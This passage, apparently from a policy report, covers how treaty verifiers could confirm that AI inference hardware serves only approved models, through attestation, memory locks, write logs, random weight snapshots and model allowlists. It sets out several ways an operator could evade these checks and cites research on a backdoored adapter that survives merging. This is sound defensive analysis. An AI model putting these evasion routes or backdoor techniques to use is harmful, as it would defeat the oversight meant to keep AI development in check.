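A nonce proves that a report was newly signed, but the measurement in it may be old. If a CVM starts in March and a verifier requests a report in June, the report contains the launch digest from March. It omits any changes made in between unless software in the CVM recorded them.

Once the weights are loaded, dm-verity does not protect the copy in GPU memory. The GPU can write to that memory, so whether the weights stay the same depends on the software. The verifier has to rely on two facts to infer that the weights have not changed: the approved software does not modify them, and nobody has replaced or taken over that software since launch.

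Ordinary inference software may fail the first condition. vLLM, a widely used inference program, can replace a model's weights while running. Developers use this in reinforcement learning, where a server that generates rollouts needs the latest weights every few minutes. An operator could run an unmodified copy of vLLM, pass attestation, and then load new weights through a documented function. The verifier would have to require a version without that function.

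The second condition depends on the security of everything in the CVM. Gloria Z points out that an attacker who takes over the kernel can alter programs, swap software libraries or edit settings after boot without changing the launch digest. Here the suspect is the operator, who can send the CVM any input, whereas attackers usually have to find a way in from outside.

Operators of private services reduce this risk by leaving out whatever they can. Meta removes all non-essential services from its CVMs, and Google allows no shell access, so nobody can log in and type commands. Meta also reboots its CVMs regularly, which limits how long an intruder could remain. A verifier could ask for the same measures and set a maximum age for launch digests.

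Hashing the weights again while the model is running would give better evidence. The measured software could include a program that hashes the weights in GPU memory on request and adds the result to the signed report along with the nonce. At the GPU speeds in the previous section, hashing a terabyte would take seconds. The verifier would then have a measurement of the weights at that moment, but would still depend on the CVM's kernel to run the hashing program correctly.

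### Inputs outside the measurement

A launch digest can match even when the machine behaves differently, because the software also responds to inputs the digest does not cover. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a twelve-week security review conducted before the service launched, found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Several would have let someone at Meta read users' messages while attestation still succeeded.

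*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes one of the main flaws found in the audit. The confidential virtual machine (CVM) read a file of environment variables, which are settings for programs, after the CPU had computed the launch digest. One variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load an extra library whenever a program starts. An insider could have used it to run malicious code inside the CVM without changing the digest. On declared inference hardware, the same method could add a training routine to an approved inference program.

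Another flaw involved ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. The hypervisor supplies these tables, and the measurement did not cover them, so a malicious hypervisor could have listed a fake device that could read and write any part of the CVM's memory. Trail of Bits was concerned about stolen messages, but write access would also let an operator alter anything in the CVM's main memory, including weights on their way to the GPU.

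The phone's check of the report had two further flaws. It accepted the firmware version given in the report instead of the one in AMD's certificate, so someone who had broken into old, vulnerable firmware could have claimed to be running a patched version. The reports also lacked a nonce, so an attacker who compromised one CVM once could have kept its report and keys and used them on a fake server indefinitely.

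One issue listed in the Trail of Bits review is that Meta stored and loaded models as pickle files. Pickle is a Python format that can run code when a program opens the file. A model in this format can therefore contain a hidden program as well as weights, and approving its hash approves both. An agreement should allow only formats that contain nothing but data.

Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partly fixed four. The other eight were minor, and Meta gave reasons for leaving them. Trail of Bits concluded that the problems lay in Meta's implementation and that the TEE model was sound. It also expected other services to repeat the same mistakes.

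That conclusion is less encouraging for a treaty than for companies. Meta wanted reviewers to find the flaws and then repaired them, whereas a state planning to cheat would have reason to introduce a flaw that looks like an accident. The verifier would need to read the source code of everything in the CVM and confirm that the measured program was compiled from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the code separately and checks that the results are identical. Trail of Bits found that outsiders could not yet do this with Meta's CVMs, and describes full reproducibility as a continuing challenge.

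### The second virtual machine

A CVM's report describes only that CVM, even when it is running exactly the right software and its weights have not changed. As Gloria Z notes, the hypervisor could start a second CVM with a different model or no monitoring, and neither could see the other. On an eight-GPU server, the operator might give six GPUs to the approved CVM, which would pass every check, and two to a secret one.

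Gloria Z estimates how much this matters for a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second. The time needed to reach a total of C operations in secret is

t = C / (f · N · r)

where N is the number of GPUs, r is the speed of each, and f is the hidden share of their capacity. MIRI's draft agreement has a strict threshold of 10^24 operations for training. With f = 1%, the hidden capacity is 0.01 × 10,000 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations per second, so

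t = 10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

Gloria Z rounds this to 100 days, in which the hidden GPUs would perform 8.6 × 10^23 operations. Both figures assume the GPUs always run at full speed. Real training runs often achieve around 40% of that, which would increase the time to about 290 days.

The same formula gives the accuracy that a verifier needs. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so one GPU at full speed performs 3.15 × 10^22 operations a year, and 32 GPUs (four servers) are enough to cross the threshold. At 40% of full speed, it takes 80 GPUs (ten servers). Faster chips would reduce these numbers, but the size of the site doesn't affect them, so a verifier must account for a larger share of capacity at a larger site. To rule out a violation within a year, the verifier would have to account for more than 99% of capacity in a data center with 10,000 GPUs and more than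 99.9% in one with 100,000.

A roll call of the GPUs would make such servers harder to hide. The verifier could send a nonce to every declared machine simultaneously and require a report from every GPU within seconds. Each GPU signs with its own key, so the verifier could check for missing keys. It would also need a register linking each key to a physical machine, or a GPU in another building could respond in place of a missing one. Trail of Bits raised a similar problem with WhatsApp, whose phone app would accept a report from any genuine AMD machine. Meta now keeps a log of authorised machines.

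An operator could still pass every roll call by training between them. For example, the whole data center could stop serving users for about 14 minutes each night, or 1% of the day, train, and then restart the approved CVMs. Roll calls at random times would probably catch this within a few months. With one roll call a day, the chance of missing the nightly training for 100 days is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and with four a day it falls below 2%. The reports could also include how long each CVM has been running, measured with SEV-SNP's clock, which the hypervisor cannot alter. Frequent restarts would show up as short running times.

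Broken equipment is a harder problem because a data center with 10,000 GPUs will usually have some out of service, and an operator could easily claim that 32 missing GPUs were awaiting repair. Inspectors might have to disconnect or seal every GPU that failed to respond.

Apple's arrangement with Google comes closest to a report on the whole machine. According to Apple's June 2026 announcement, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, some of Apple's AI features now run on Google's servers, with Intel CPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Apple subjects the host's software to the same public inspection as the software in the CVMs. It also keeps a permanent ledger of the machines involved and requires attestations from at least two independent vendors for the most sensitive components. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the two companies wrote the host software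 as open source so others can examine it.

A treaty could build on this by requiring host software that starts only approved CVMs. While that software was running, a second virtual machine could not run on the same server, and the Titan chip's record of the boot process should show whether the operator had started other software instead. Apple's system was still a preview in the summer of 2026 and lacked some planned protections. Google also has a commercial interest in making it work.

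## Read-only memory, write logs and periodic snapshots

Hashing the weights at loading verifies them only at that moment, and a served model may stay in an accelerator's memory for months. To prevent or detect later changes, the hardware could block writes to the weights, log those writes, or hash the weights again at times the operator cannot predict. Ordinary GPUs can already block writes, but the operator's own software controls when they do.

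### How a GPU marks memory as read-only

Programs on a GPU use virtual addresses, which a circuit called the memory management unit (MMU) translates into physical addresses using a page table. Each entry in the table covers one page of memory and holds the page's physical location and a few one-bit settings. According to NVIDIA's *Pascal MMU Format Changes*, which covers the GPUs the company introduced in 2016, pages can be 4 KB, 64 KB or 2 MB, and one of the settings makes a page read-only. If a program tries to write to a read-only page, the MMU blocks the write and raises a fault.

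Newer GPUs also let software mark memory pages as read-only. To protect one chip's 125 GB share of a terabyte model, software would set the read-only bit in about 60,000 page table entries, one for each 2 MB page. Inference could continue at full speed, with the KV cache in other pages that stay writable.

But the software that sets the bit can also clear it. On Linux, that software is the driver, the program through which the operating system controls the GPU. Fernandes, in *[PATCH v7 08/23] nova-core*, submitted driver code for Hopper and later GPUs in which a single yes-or-no argument, "writable", decides whether a new page table entry allows writes. Applications also have some control through cuMemSetAccess, a function listed in NVIDIA's *Virtual Memory Management* that sets the access rights for a range of addresses. An operator could make the weights writable, train, and make them read-only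 again, and the page table would look the same as before.

The read-only bit in a page table applies to the entry, not to the memory it points to, so even an unaltered table can mislead a verifier. Two entries can point to the same physical page, one read-only and the other writable. A verifier who checked only the inference program's entries could find all the weights marked read-only while another program was overwriting them.

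### Other routes to the same memory

Some parts of a server can bypass these entries. The host CPU has a window into GPU memory that does not depend on the MMU, according to *PRAMIN aperture mechanism* in the Linux kernel's documentation. The driver needs this window to build the page tables. The window is only 1 MiB wide, so software would have to move it about 119,000 times to cover 125 GB. It is therefore awkward to use for rewriting a whole model, but it is easily large enough for altering a few page-table entries. The documentation covers GPUs up to Ampere, the generation before Hopper, and cautions that later ones may differ.

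Copy engines are circuits that move data without occupying the GPU's computing cores. They normally use virtual addresses, but privileged software can give them physical ones. Network cards can also access GPU memory directly, through a feature called GPUDirect RDMA. A program can request this access when it allocates memory, according to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Introducing Low-Level GPU Virtual Memory Management*.

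The GPU's firmware has the widest access. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a technical report on building verification into AI chips, describes the GPU System Processor, a small processor that communicates with the driver and has full access to the GPU, including its memory controllers. Only the manufacturer can sign this processor's firmware, so the operator cannot easily change it, but a verifier would still have to trust the manufacturer.

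Nvidia's confidential mode closes some of these routes. It keeps out the host and, as Petrie and Aarne note, blocks direct memory access by third-party devices. But the driver inside the confidential virtual machine still controls the page tables.

To stop the operator from changing the weights, a lock would have to work on physical addresses in the memory controller, which all these routes pass through. Firmware would load the weights, hash them in place and compare the result with the approved value. It would then write the first and last addresses of the region into lock registers, and the controller would refuse every write to that region until the next reset. A reset would have to wipe the memory, because otherwise the operator could unlock the region, alter the weights and lock it again without a new hash. The signed attestation would need to include the locked range, the hash and the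 number of resets.

The controller would also need to allow writes for repairs. It has to write corrected data back when it fixes a flipped bit, and an honest operator needs some way to reload a block that can't be corrected. The simplest rule would be to allow a reload only if the new block matches the approved hash tree.

Locks of this kind already exist on a smaller scale. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small control cores based on RISC-V, an open processor design, on each GPU. RISC-V lets software lock a range of addresses against a core's own writes until that core resets. Extending the lock to cover every route into HBM would require the manufacturer's help and probably new silicon. No manufacturer advertises such a lock, so it still appears to be only a proposal.

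### Models fixed in silicon

A chip can avoid the problem by having no way to write the weights. Taalas, a startup in Toronto, stores them in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory sets through the pattern of the chip's wiring. Its first chip, the HC1, runs only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Changing the model means manufacturing new chips with two different metal layers, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026). Taalas says it can go from a set of weights to working cards in two months.

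The verifier would still have to confirm that the factory put the right weights in the chips. It could inspect the design files, cut open and scan a random sample of chips, or compare the chips' answers with those of the approved model. The check would have to use the quantized version of that model. Bajic concedes in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the company's launch statement, that the HC1's mix of 3-bit and 6-bit weights makes the model somewhat worse than it is on a GPU.

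The HC1 also has writable memory, which holds the KV cache and low-rank adapters, so an operator can change the model's behaviour without changing the ROM. Training an adapter on the chip would be awkward, because a backward pass multiplies by the same matrices in transposed form, and the ROM circuits, whose details Taalas keeps secret, may not be able to do that. But some training methods need only forward passes. They make small random changes to the adapter, score the answers and keep the changes that help. These methods are usually inefficient, but the chip's speed of 17,000 tokens a second for a single user could make up for some of that.

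A model whose weights are never updated becomes outdated. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* points out that Llama 3.1 dates from mid-2024 and was already old when the HC1 appeared. A halt on training would weaken this objection, since no better models would be coming, but models would still need repairs. If someone found a prompt that reliably made a fixed model give dangerous instructions, the operator could filter its inputs, load a corrective adapter or replace the chips. Taalas told The Next Platform that training a model costs about 100 times as much as obtaining customised chips in reasonable volumes. At that ratio, replacing the chips for a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $10 million, and the operator would wait two months for them.

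The technology is also at an early stage. Taalas offers the HC1 through a trial service, and SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) calls it a test chip. The next generation should hold 20 billion weights per chip, so a trillion-weight model would need 50 chips. Taalas plans to put a frontier model on this hardware in the winter of 2026–27. AMD agreed in August 2026 to buy the company, subject to regulatory approval, and plans systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026). Such systems would suit arms control poorly, because the GPUs would bring back the writable memory that the ROM had removed.

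### What a log can record

If the hardware cannot prevent writes, perhaps it can record them. A GPU with 3 TB/s of memory bandwidth could write up to 47 billion blocks of 64 bytes each second. A minimal log entry of 16 bytes, with an address and a time but none of the data, would then produce

(3 × 10^12 / 64) × 16 = 7.5 × 10^11 bytes per second, or 750 GB/s.

Petrie and Aarne put the capacity of a modern network card at 100 GB/s, so the chip's network connection could not carry the log. Inference reads far more than it writes, but even if writes took up only 1% of memory bandwidth, each chip would produce about 650 TB of log entries a day, and 10,000 chips would produce 6.5 million TB. Nearly all the entries would record writes to the KV cache and other temporary data.

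A practical log would record events that could allow the weights to change, such as loading a model, changing the permissions on its pages, opening its memory to another device, updating firmware and resetting the chip. If each chip recorded 100 such events a day at 500 bytes each, 10,000 chips would produce 500 MB a day, which a verifier could keep indefinitely. The log would be reliable only if writing to the weights always required one of these events. On a current GPU, firmware could write to the weights without changing any permission, so an event log needs the lock described above or something like it.

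The chip can stop the operator from editing old entries by linking them in a hash chain, like the registers in measured boot: each new value is a hash of the previous value and the new entry. Changing or deleting entry 500 therefore changes every value from that point on. The operator could still recalculate the rest of the chain, so the latest value has to leave the operator's control regularly, for example by sending it to the verifier every hour. The operator could also stop the log before an incriminating event. Regular entries with a counter, written even when nothing has happened, would make the missing hours visible.

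Adding an event to the chain takes one hash, which is negligible computation. But the chain protects only the events the chip has added to it, so a compromised logging program can leave an event out from the start.

Of these methods, logs of loaded software are the closest to existing products. Petrie and Aarne describe work by the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab on recording how a model was trained. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software the machine started with, and a session key signs any code or data the machine loads later. This approach could also be used to record every model loaded for inference. It relies on the TEE, which Petrie and Aarne think is probably not secure against sophisticated parties with unrestricted physical access.

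### Memory integrity trees

An integrity tree lets a chip detect changes to its memory without logging them. The usual version protects against someone who tampers with memory from outside the chip. For each block of, say, 64 bytes, the chip stores a tag that it calculates from the block's contents, its address, a secret key and a counter that goes up with every write. When the chip reads the block, it recalculates the tag and stops if the result differs from the stored tag.

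If an attacker put back an old block together with its old tag and counter, the tag would still match. To detect this, the chip protects groups of counters with further tags and counters, level by level, until a single counter covers everything. It keeps that counter inside the processor, where the attacker cannot reset it.

Intel's first version of SGX, a TEE for CPUs introduced in 2015, used such a tree for a 128 MB region, and the tree took up about a quarter of that region. Intel dropped the tree when it later extended SGX on server chips to hundreds of gigabytes. For HBM, an 8-byte tag on every 64-byte block would add an eighth to the memory required. A 125 GB share of a model would need almost 16 GB of tags, and together they would leave practically no room for a KV cache in an H200's 141 GB. Reading the tags would also use bandwidth. Token generation is usually limited by how fast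 the chip can read the weights, so its speed would fall by about 11%, and checking the counters would slow it further.

This kind of tree would not stop the operator from changing the weights. If the operator's own software writes new weights, the chip treats this as a normal write and updates the tags.

Because the weights should never change, the design can be simpler and stricter. The chip could hold a fixed Merkle tree with the approved root and check each block as it reads it, much as dm-verity does for a disk. With blocks of 4,096 bytes and 32-byte hashes, the lowest level of the tree would take up about 1 GB per chip. An altered block would fail the check at its next use, however it was changed. Unlike a lock on a region of memory, this would also check the copy that the model actually uses. But the chip would need dedicated circuits to hash data as fast as it reads them, at up to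 3 TB/s, which is more than 30 times the speed of the parallel GPU hashing described earlier. Researchers have simulated integrity trees for GPU memory, but Hopper does not even encrypt its HBM.

### Shavit's snapshots

Hashing the weights occasionally adds far less overhead than checking every read. In Shavit's 2023 scheme, firmware interrupts the chip with a very small probability at each clock cycle and briefly freezes its work. The firmware then hashes the chip's share of the weights and sends a full copy to storage that the prover controls. It can store the hash in on-chip memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, the chip can sign the hash and send it to a server that the verifier trusts. In that case, the chip cannot resume work until the server confirms receipt.

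Later, an inspector collects the hashes. Shavit calls hardware declared for inference a particularly straightforward case. There, the inspector could compare each hash with those of approved models and ask for the stored copy only if none matched.

The firmware has to locate the weights in memory, and their location varies between programs. Shavit suggests either saving a copy of the compiled program with each snapshot, so that an inspector can work out how it used the memory, or allowing only programs that a trusted server has checked and signed.

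The prover must also be unable to replace the firmware. The chip would accept only versions that the manufacturer had signed, and the manufacturer would sign only versions that take snapshots. Older versions would have to stop working, or the prover could reinstall one. Shavit cites Nvidia's limits on cryptocurrency mining as a similar use of firmware. That precedent is not encouraging, because Nvidia accidentally released a driver in 2021 that removed the limit on one of its graphics cards.

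Hopper GPUs accept only signed firmware and can produce attestations, so part of the foundation exists. The snapshot firmware itself exists only on paper.

### Changes between snapshots

An operator could alter the weights after one snapshot and restore them before the next. Shavit's examples assume an average of 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, or one every ten days. If the operator keeps altered weights on several chips for a total of D chip-days, the probability that no snapshot records them is

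e^(−0.1 · D)

One altered chip would escape notice for a day about 90% of the time. If the operator altered 1,000 chips for one hour, D would be about 42 and the chance of escaping notice would be only 1.6%. Reaching MIRI's threshold of 10^24 operations takes about 11,600 chip-days at 10^15 operations a second, during which the firmware would take more than 1,100 snapshots. The snapshots would therefore catch a large training run, but they would probably miss a brief change to a few chips, such as loading an unapproved model for an afternoon. The calculation also assumes that the snapshots cover the memory used for training.

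The prover must not be able to predict when a snapshot will be taken. A prover with a clean copy of the approved weights in the server's main memory could restore 125 GB over a standard PCIe connection in about two seconds, and faster from a neighbouring GPU. Shavit therefore prefers random interrupts on the chip to requests from a central server. A request has to travel through the prover's network, where software could delay it until the approved weights are restored.

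### How many chips to check

If the hashes go to a trusted server, the verifier can examine all of them. If they stay on the chips, or if the verifier also wants to look for physical tampering, it has to take a sample. The formula for sampling blocks of weights applies here too. If a fraction f of the chips carry altered weights and the verifier checks n chips at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

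1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The result hardly depends on the total number of chips, so 300 checks are enough for 10,000 chips or ten million, as long as 1% of them are altered.

At a large site, however, a cheater needs far less than 1% of the chips. The 32 GPUs that could cross MIRI's threshold in a year make up 0.32% of 10,000 chips, and the verifier would need about 935 checks for the same 95% chance. With 100,000 chips, it would need about 9,400 checks.

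The formula also assumes that a check always recognises an altered chip. If a check recognises one only with probability q, f becomes f × q. Suppose the operator restores the approved weights for half of each day and a check shows only what is in memory at that moment. Then q = 0.5, and 300 checks have only a 78% chance of finding at least one altered chip. A stored history of snapshots raises q, because an inspector can find evidence of an alteration even after the operator has restored the approved weights.

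Shavit's own formula combines the two effects. At the same snapshot rate, it implies that a site of 10,000 H100s needs about 760 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a year-long run of 10^24 operations within a month of its end. Shavit also considered a worldwide stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, for which catching a run of 10^25 operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

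Remote checks would be much faster than physical inspections, since a server can request 9,400 signed hashes in seconds. Shavit insists on physical inspections because a state with unlimited access to its chips could defeat their attestation and signed firmware, but would usually leave damage that inspectors could see.

### Hardware that the operator does not control

Locks, logs and snapshots all need a component that keeps working even against the operator's wishes. Petrie and Aarne propose one, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), in a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. In their design, a guarantee processor observes what the accelerator does and checks it against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects the processor and the accelerator from physical tampering. The guarantee processor would be small and its design public, so that rival states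 could examine it. It could sign a statement that the rules had been met, without revealing the model.

A guarantee processor could take Shavit's snapshots if it had access to HBM. It could be a separate device in one of the server's PCIe slots. Nvidia already supports direct memory access for such devices, but its confidential mode would have to change to allow it. Petrie and Aarne also warn that a sophisticated operator might falsify the data, which pass through several other components on the way.

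They favour replacing the network card. The replacement can also read HBM, and at 100 GB/s it could copy a 125 GB share of a model in 1.25 seconds if it carried no other traffic. In what they call an interlock design, all data entering or leaving the accelerator would have to pass through the guarantee processor. The processor could then log every model the accelerator loaded and block those without approval. Writes inside the accelerator would not pass through the processor, so it would still need snapshots to detect changes to weights already there.

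Placing the guarantee processor on the accelerator chip would be the most secure option and the slowest to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the design work would take one to four years and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the changeover would come between late 2030 and late 2034. A halt on new models might delay it further, because operators would have less reason to replace chips that still worked.

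Petrie and Aarne suggest that snapshots could also be taken by processors inside the HBM, which memory manufacturers are developing to speed up AI calculations. Taking them there would bring the check closer to the weights than any other option, and the same memory design could serve accelerators from several companies.

FlexHEG is still a research programme. At the time of the 2025 report, the prototype measured a chip's power use but did not read its memory. Secure enclosures are on sale for small devices that store cryptographic keys, but accelerators produce far more heat and need regular maintenance. Petrie and Aarne wanted the technology ready for large-scale use by 2027. That now looks achievable only for simple retrofits, if at all.

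*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that verifying rules for AI data centers in general appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme it describes requires them to build and install specialised verification hardware. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the American think tank IFP, recommends a publicly funded programme to develop such technology.

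## Lists of approved models and adapters on clusters that swap them

Locks and snapshots are easiest to interpret when one model stays on a chip for months, but many commercial clusters host dozens of models and move them in and out of accelerator memory all day. To track these swaps, a verifier needs a reliable record of each load and an allowlist, a list of the hashes of everything the operator may load.

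### How serving clusters move models

Most models on a large platform get few requests, so giving each its own GPUs wastes hardware. Loading a model only when someone asks for it saves GPUs but takes time. According to the vLLM project (2025), an ordinary switch between models takes 30 to more than 100 seconds, and the "sleep mode" in its inference program is 18 to 200 times faster. Level 1 sleep moves the weights to the server's main memory, and waking copies them back. Level 2 discards the weights, so the operator has to supply them again.

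A model can wake from either kind of sleep with changed weights. A level 1 wake doesn't read the disk, so dm-verity's checks don't apply. For level 2, vLLM's *Sleep Mode* documentation for Huawei's Ascend chips marks the point during waking when the operator can "reload or update" the weights. The loader, the program that puts weights on the chip, should therefore treat every wake as a new load and hash the weights again.

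Sleep can also free 90% or more of a GPU's memory, according to vLLM's *Sleep Mode* documentation for other chips. An operator could put an approved model to sleep, train a different one in the freed memory, and then wake the approved model with its hash unchanged.

Alibaba's Aegaeon switches models even more often, and can pause one model between two tokens of an answer to run another. In a trial on Alibaba's model marketplace, it served tens of models with 213 GPUs instead of 1,192. Alibaba Cloud (2025) says Aegaeon's core technology now runs in its Model Studio service. If a treaty banned swapping, an operator like Alibaba would need about 5.6 times as many GPUs.

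*Scepsy* (2026) describes a system that keeps every model in memory and that outperformed Aegaeon on tasks that combine several models. A verifier would prefer this arrangement because the weights could be hashed once and then locked, but it works only when all the models fit in memory.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to check. Their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. MoE-Infinity and FineMoE, two of the systems that *C2CServe* (2026) compares with its own, save GPU memory by caching only some experts there. Other software moves busy experts between chips to even out the load. The whole model may never be in HBM at one time, so the loader has to check each expert as it arrives, using the model's Merkle tree.

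All the experts must match the root of the same model. Two approved models with the same architecture have tensors with the same names and shapes, so if the loader accepted any expert from any approved model, an operator could mix experts from both into a third model that nobody had approved.

Checking every load takes some of the chip's time. If a chip switches models every ten seconds and hashes 90 GB/s, the GPU speed derived earlier, a 16 GB model takes 0.18 seconds to hash, or about 2% of the chip's time. A 125 GB share of a terabyte model takes 1.4 seconds, or 14%. Rehashing therefore takes little time for the small models that operators swap most often, but much more for the largest ones, which are better left in place.

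### What an adapter adds

Low-rank adaptation leaves a weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + s · B · A

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the adapter's rank, and s is a scale factor. The adapter therefore has r(d + k) numbers, compared with d × k in W. With r = 16 and d = k = 8,192, the adapter has 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% of the 67,108,864 in W.

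If a trillion-weight model consisted of such matrices, an adapter for all of them would have about 4 billion numbers and take up 8 GB at two bytes each. Splitting it across eight chips would put 1 GB on each, which a standard PCIe connection can deliver in about 16 milliseconds.

A server can also apply a different adapter to each request. It multiplies the inputs of all the requests in a batch by W, then adds to each result the output of that customer's B and A. Two people using the same chip at once can therefore get answers from models that behave quite differently, while the base weights in memory stay the same. If the operator can load any adapter, a matching hash of the base model is only weak evidence of what the chip is serving.

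A large enough adapter can replace the base model. At rank 8,192, B · A can equal any matrix of the same size as W, including the one that must be added to W to produce the matching matrix in a forbidden model. Such an adapter has twice as many numbers as the matrix it replaces, so a size limit would catch it. But ranks add up when adapters run together, so 512 adapters of rank 16 can have the same effect as one of rank 8,192.

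### Combining approved adapters

Developers have good reason to merge adapters trained for different tasks. *Label Free Cross Task LoRA Merging with Null Space Compression* (2026) explains that this can produce a single model with the strengths of each, without retraining on the original data. If an operator permanently adds the adapters to the base weights, the hash changes and the verifier can detect the change.

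*LoRA on the Go* (2025) selects 20 adapters for each input and combines their outputs during the forward pass, giving more influence to those that seem relevant. This produces no merged weights for inspectors to hash. They also could not test every combination, because 100 approved adapters allow about 5 × 10^20 sets of 20, even before counting different weightings.

Testing adapters one at a time doesn't show how they behave together. Their changes to a single matrix add, but later layers transform the result nonlinearly. A cheating operator could also split a forbidden change D into two adapters, a random low-rank matrix R and D − R. Each would look useless in a test, but together they would add up to D.

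Inspectors might reject adapters with no obvious purpose, so a careful cheater would build each part into a useful adapter. There is some evidence that this can work. *LoRATK* reports that an adapter with a backdoor kept its backdoor after merging with several useful adapters, which also kept their abilities.

The scale factor s also needs approval, because setting it to −1 subtracts an adapter's change instead of adding it. An adapter trained to make a model refuse dangerous requests might then make it answer more of them.

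### What an entry contains

An allowlist entry should therefore describe a complete working model, including the adapters and the code that applies them.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Base model | Root hash of the approved file, with hashes of its configuration and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) |
| Served forms | A root hash for each approved quantized version |
| Adapters | Hash, rank, scale factor and matching base model for each |
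| Combinations | Sets of adapters that may run together; otherwise one at a time |
| Inference code | Hashes of the program, its libraries and its settings |
| Validity | Entry number, start date and expiry date |
| Approval | Signatures of both parties |

Commercial services already use simpler lists. Bicakci cites Microsoft's confidential inference service, which has a publicly verifiable policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes also listing scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Scaffolds can make a model more capable without any training, so a halt on capabilities would need to cover them, but a halt on training alone could omit them and use a much shorter list.

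Names and version labels are not enough to identify code. NVIDIA's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026) warns that two servers can run different code under the same label, because developers can reassign a label such as "latest". The post describes a tool, created by Google, that records which AI programs run on a cluster. The tool recognises only certain kinds of program, and operators choose which parts of the cluster it reports on. It would help an honest operator prepare a declaration, but a verifier could not rely on it to find undeclared work.

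### Adding and withdrawing entries

To add a model, the prover would submit the model's hashes and let inspectors test it under conditions that protect the weights. The working draft on MIRI's website suggests a standard set of evaluations that could change over time. Both parties would then sign the entry, and loaders would reject any entry missing a signature. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes a similar arrangement for AI chips, in which several states set and update the rules through a secure cryptographic mechanism.

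Withdrawing an entry is politically more difficult. If withdrawal needs both signatures, the prover can keep a dangerous model in service. If either party can withdraw an entry alone, a rival can shut down services that hospitals or banks depend on. Expiry dates don't solve this, since refusing to renew an entry has the same effect as withdrawing it. A possible compromise is to let either party suspend an entry for a few days, a limited number of times a year, while a joint body reviews the case.

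Loaders also need the latest list. An operator could disconnect a server and keep using an old list that still included a withdrawn model. Each list should therefore have a number and a short lifetime, perhaps a day, and the loader should reject any list with a lower number than one it has already seen. With such a short lifetime, a long communications failure would stop new loads even at an honest operator's data center.

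### From the check to the decryption key

Weights would sit encrypted in storage. Loading a model would involve a key server, much as in the confidential inference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic:

1. The loader names the entry and adapters it wants, and the key server replies with a nonce.
2. The loader returns a signed attestation of its own code, the nonce and the identities of its GPUs.
3. The server checks that the machine is declared, the code is approved, and the entry is current and allows those adapters together.
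4. The server records the request in a log and then releases the decryption key, encrypted so that only this loader can read it.
5. The loader decrypts the weights, prepares them for the chip, hashes the result and compares it with the entry. If they differ, it wipes the memory.
6. The loader signs the outcome and sends it to the log.

The server records each load before it releases the key, so every load has a record, though a crash may keep a recorded load from finishing. The approved loader also has to be the only way to put weights on the chip.

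A verifier that held the whole key could read the weights if its spies obtained the encrypted file. The parties could instead split the key K into two random-looking parts, one held by each side:

K = K_prover ⊕ K_verifier

Here ⊕ means comparing the two parts bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. Neither part on its own reveals anything about K.

Frequent swapping puts a heavy load on this system. If 10,000 chips each switched models every ten seconds, the server would receive 1,000 requests a second. Loaders could keep a key for an hour to reduce the traffic, but a suspended model could then continue to run for up to an hour.

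According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about AI verification, confidential computing is typically not yet practical for running the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. For now, a scheme like this would suit small and medium-sized models better than the ones that would matter most to a treaty.

### The load log

A useful log records every load, sleep, wake and removal, with the time, the machine, the allowlist entry, the adapters and the hash that the loader calculated. With one switch every ten seconds, each chip would produce 8,640 records a day. At 500 bytes per record, 10,000 chips would produce about 43 GB a day, which is easy to store.

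The log can use an append-only Merkle tree instead of a hash chain, with a signed root sent to both parties every hour. The verifier could ask for a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. For a day's 86 million records, the proof needs fewer than 30 hashes. Both parties must compare the roots they receive, since a dishonest log operator could show each of them a different tree.

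An outside record could reveal loads that nobody reported. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes using network taps to hash everything that enters or leaves a data center. If the approved models were stored outside the tapped area, 40 logged loads of a terabyte model should match about 40 TB of incoming data. The taps would miss a model reloaded from main memory inside the area, so the loader would have to report those reloads.

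### Approving the code as well

A list of approved weights limits what the operator can load but not what the chip does with it. Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter option, in which an international authority certifies a specific operation, such as running Llama 70B on a particular kind of server, and issues the GPU code for it. The chips would run no other code. They rate the idea as moderately feasible and estimate it would take two to five years to develop.

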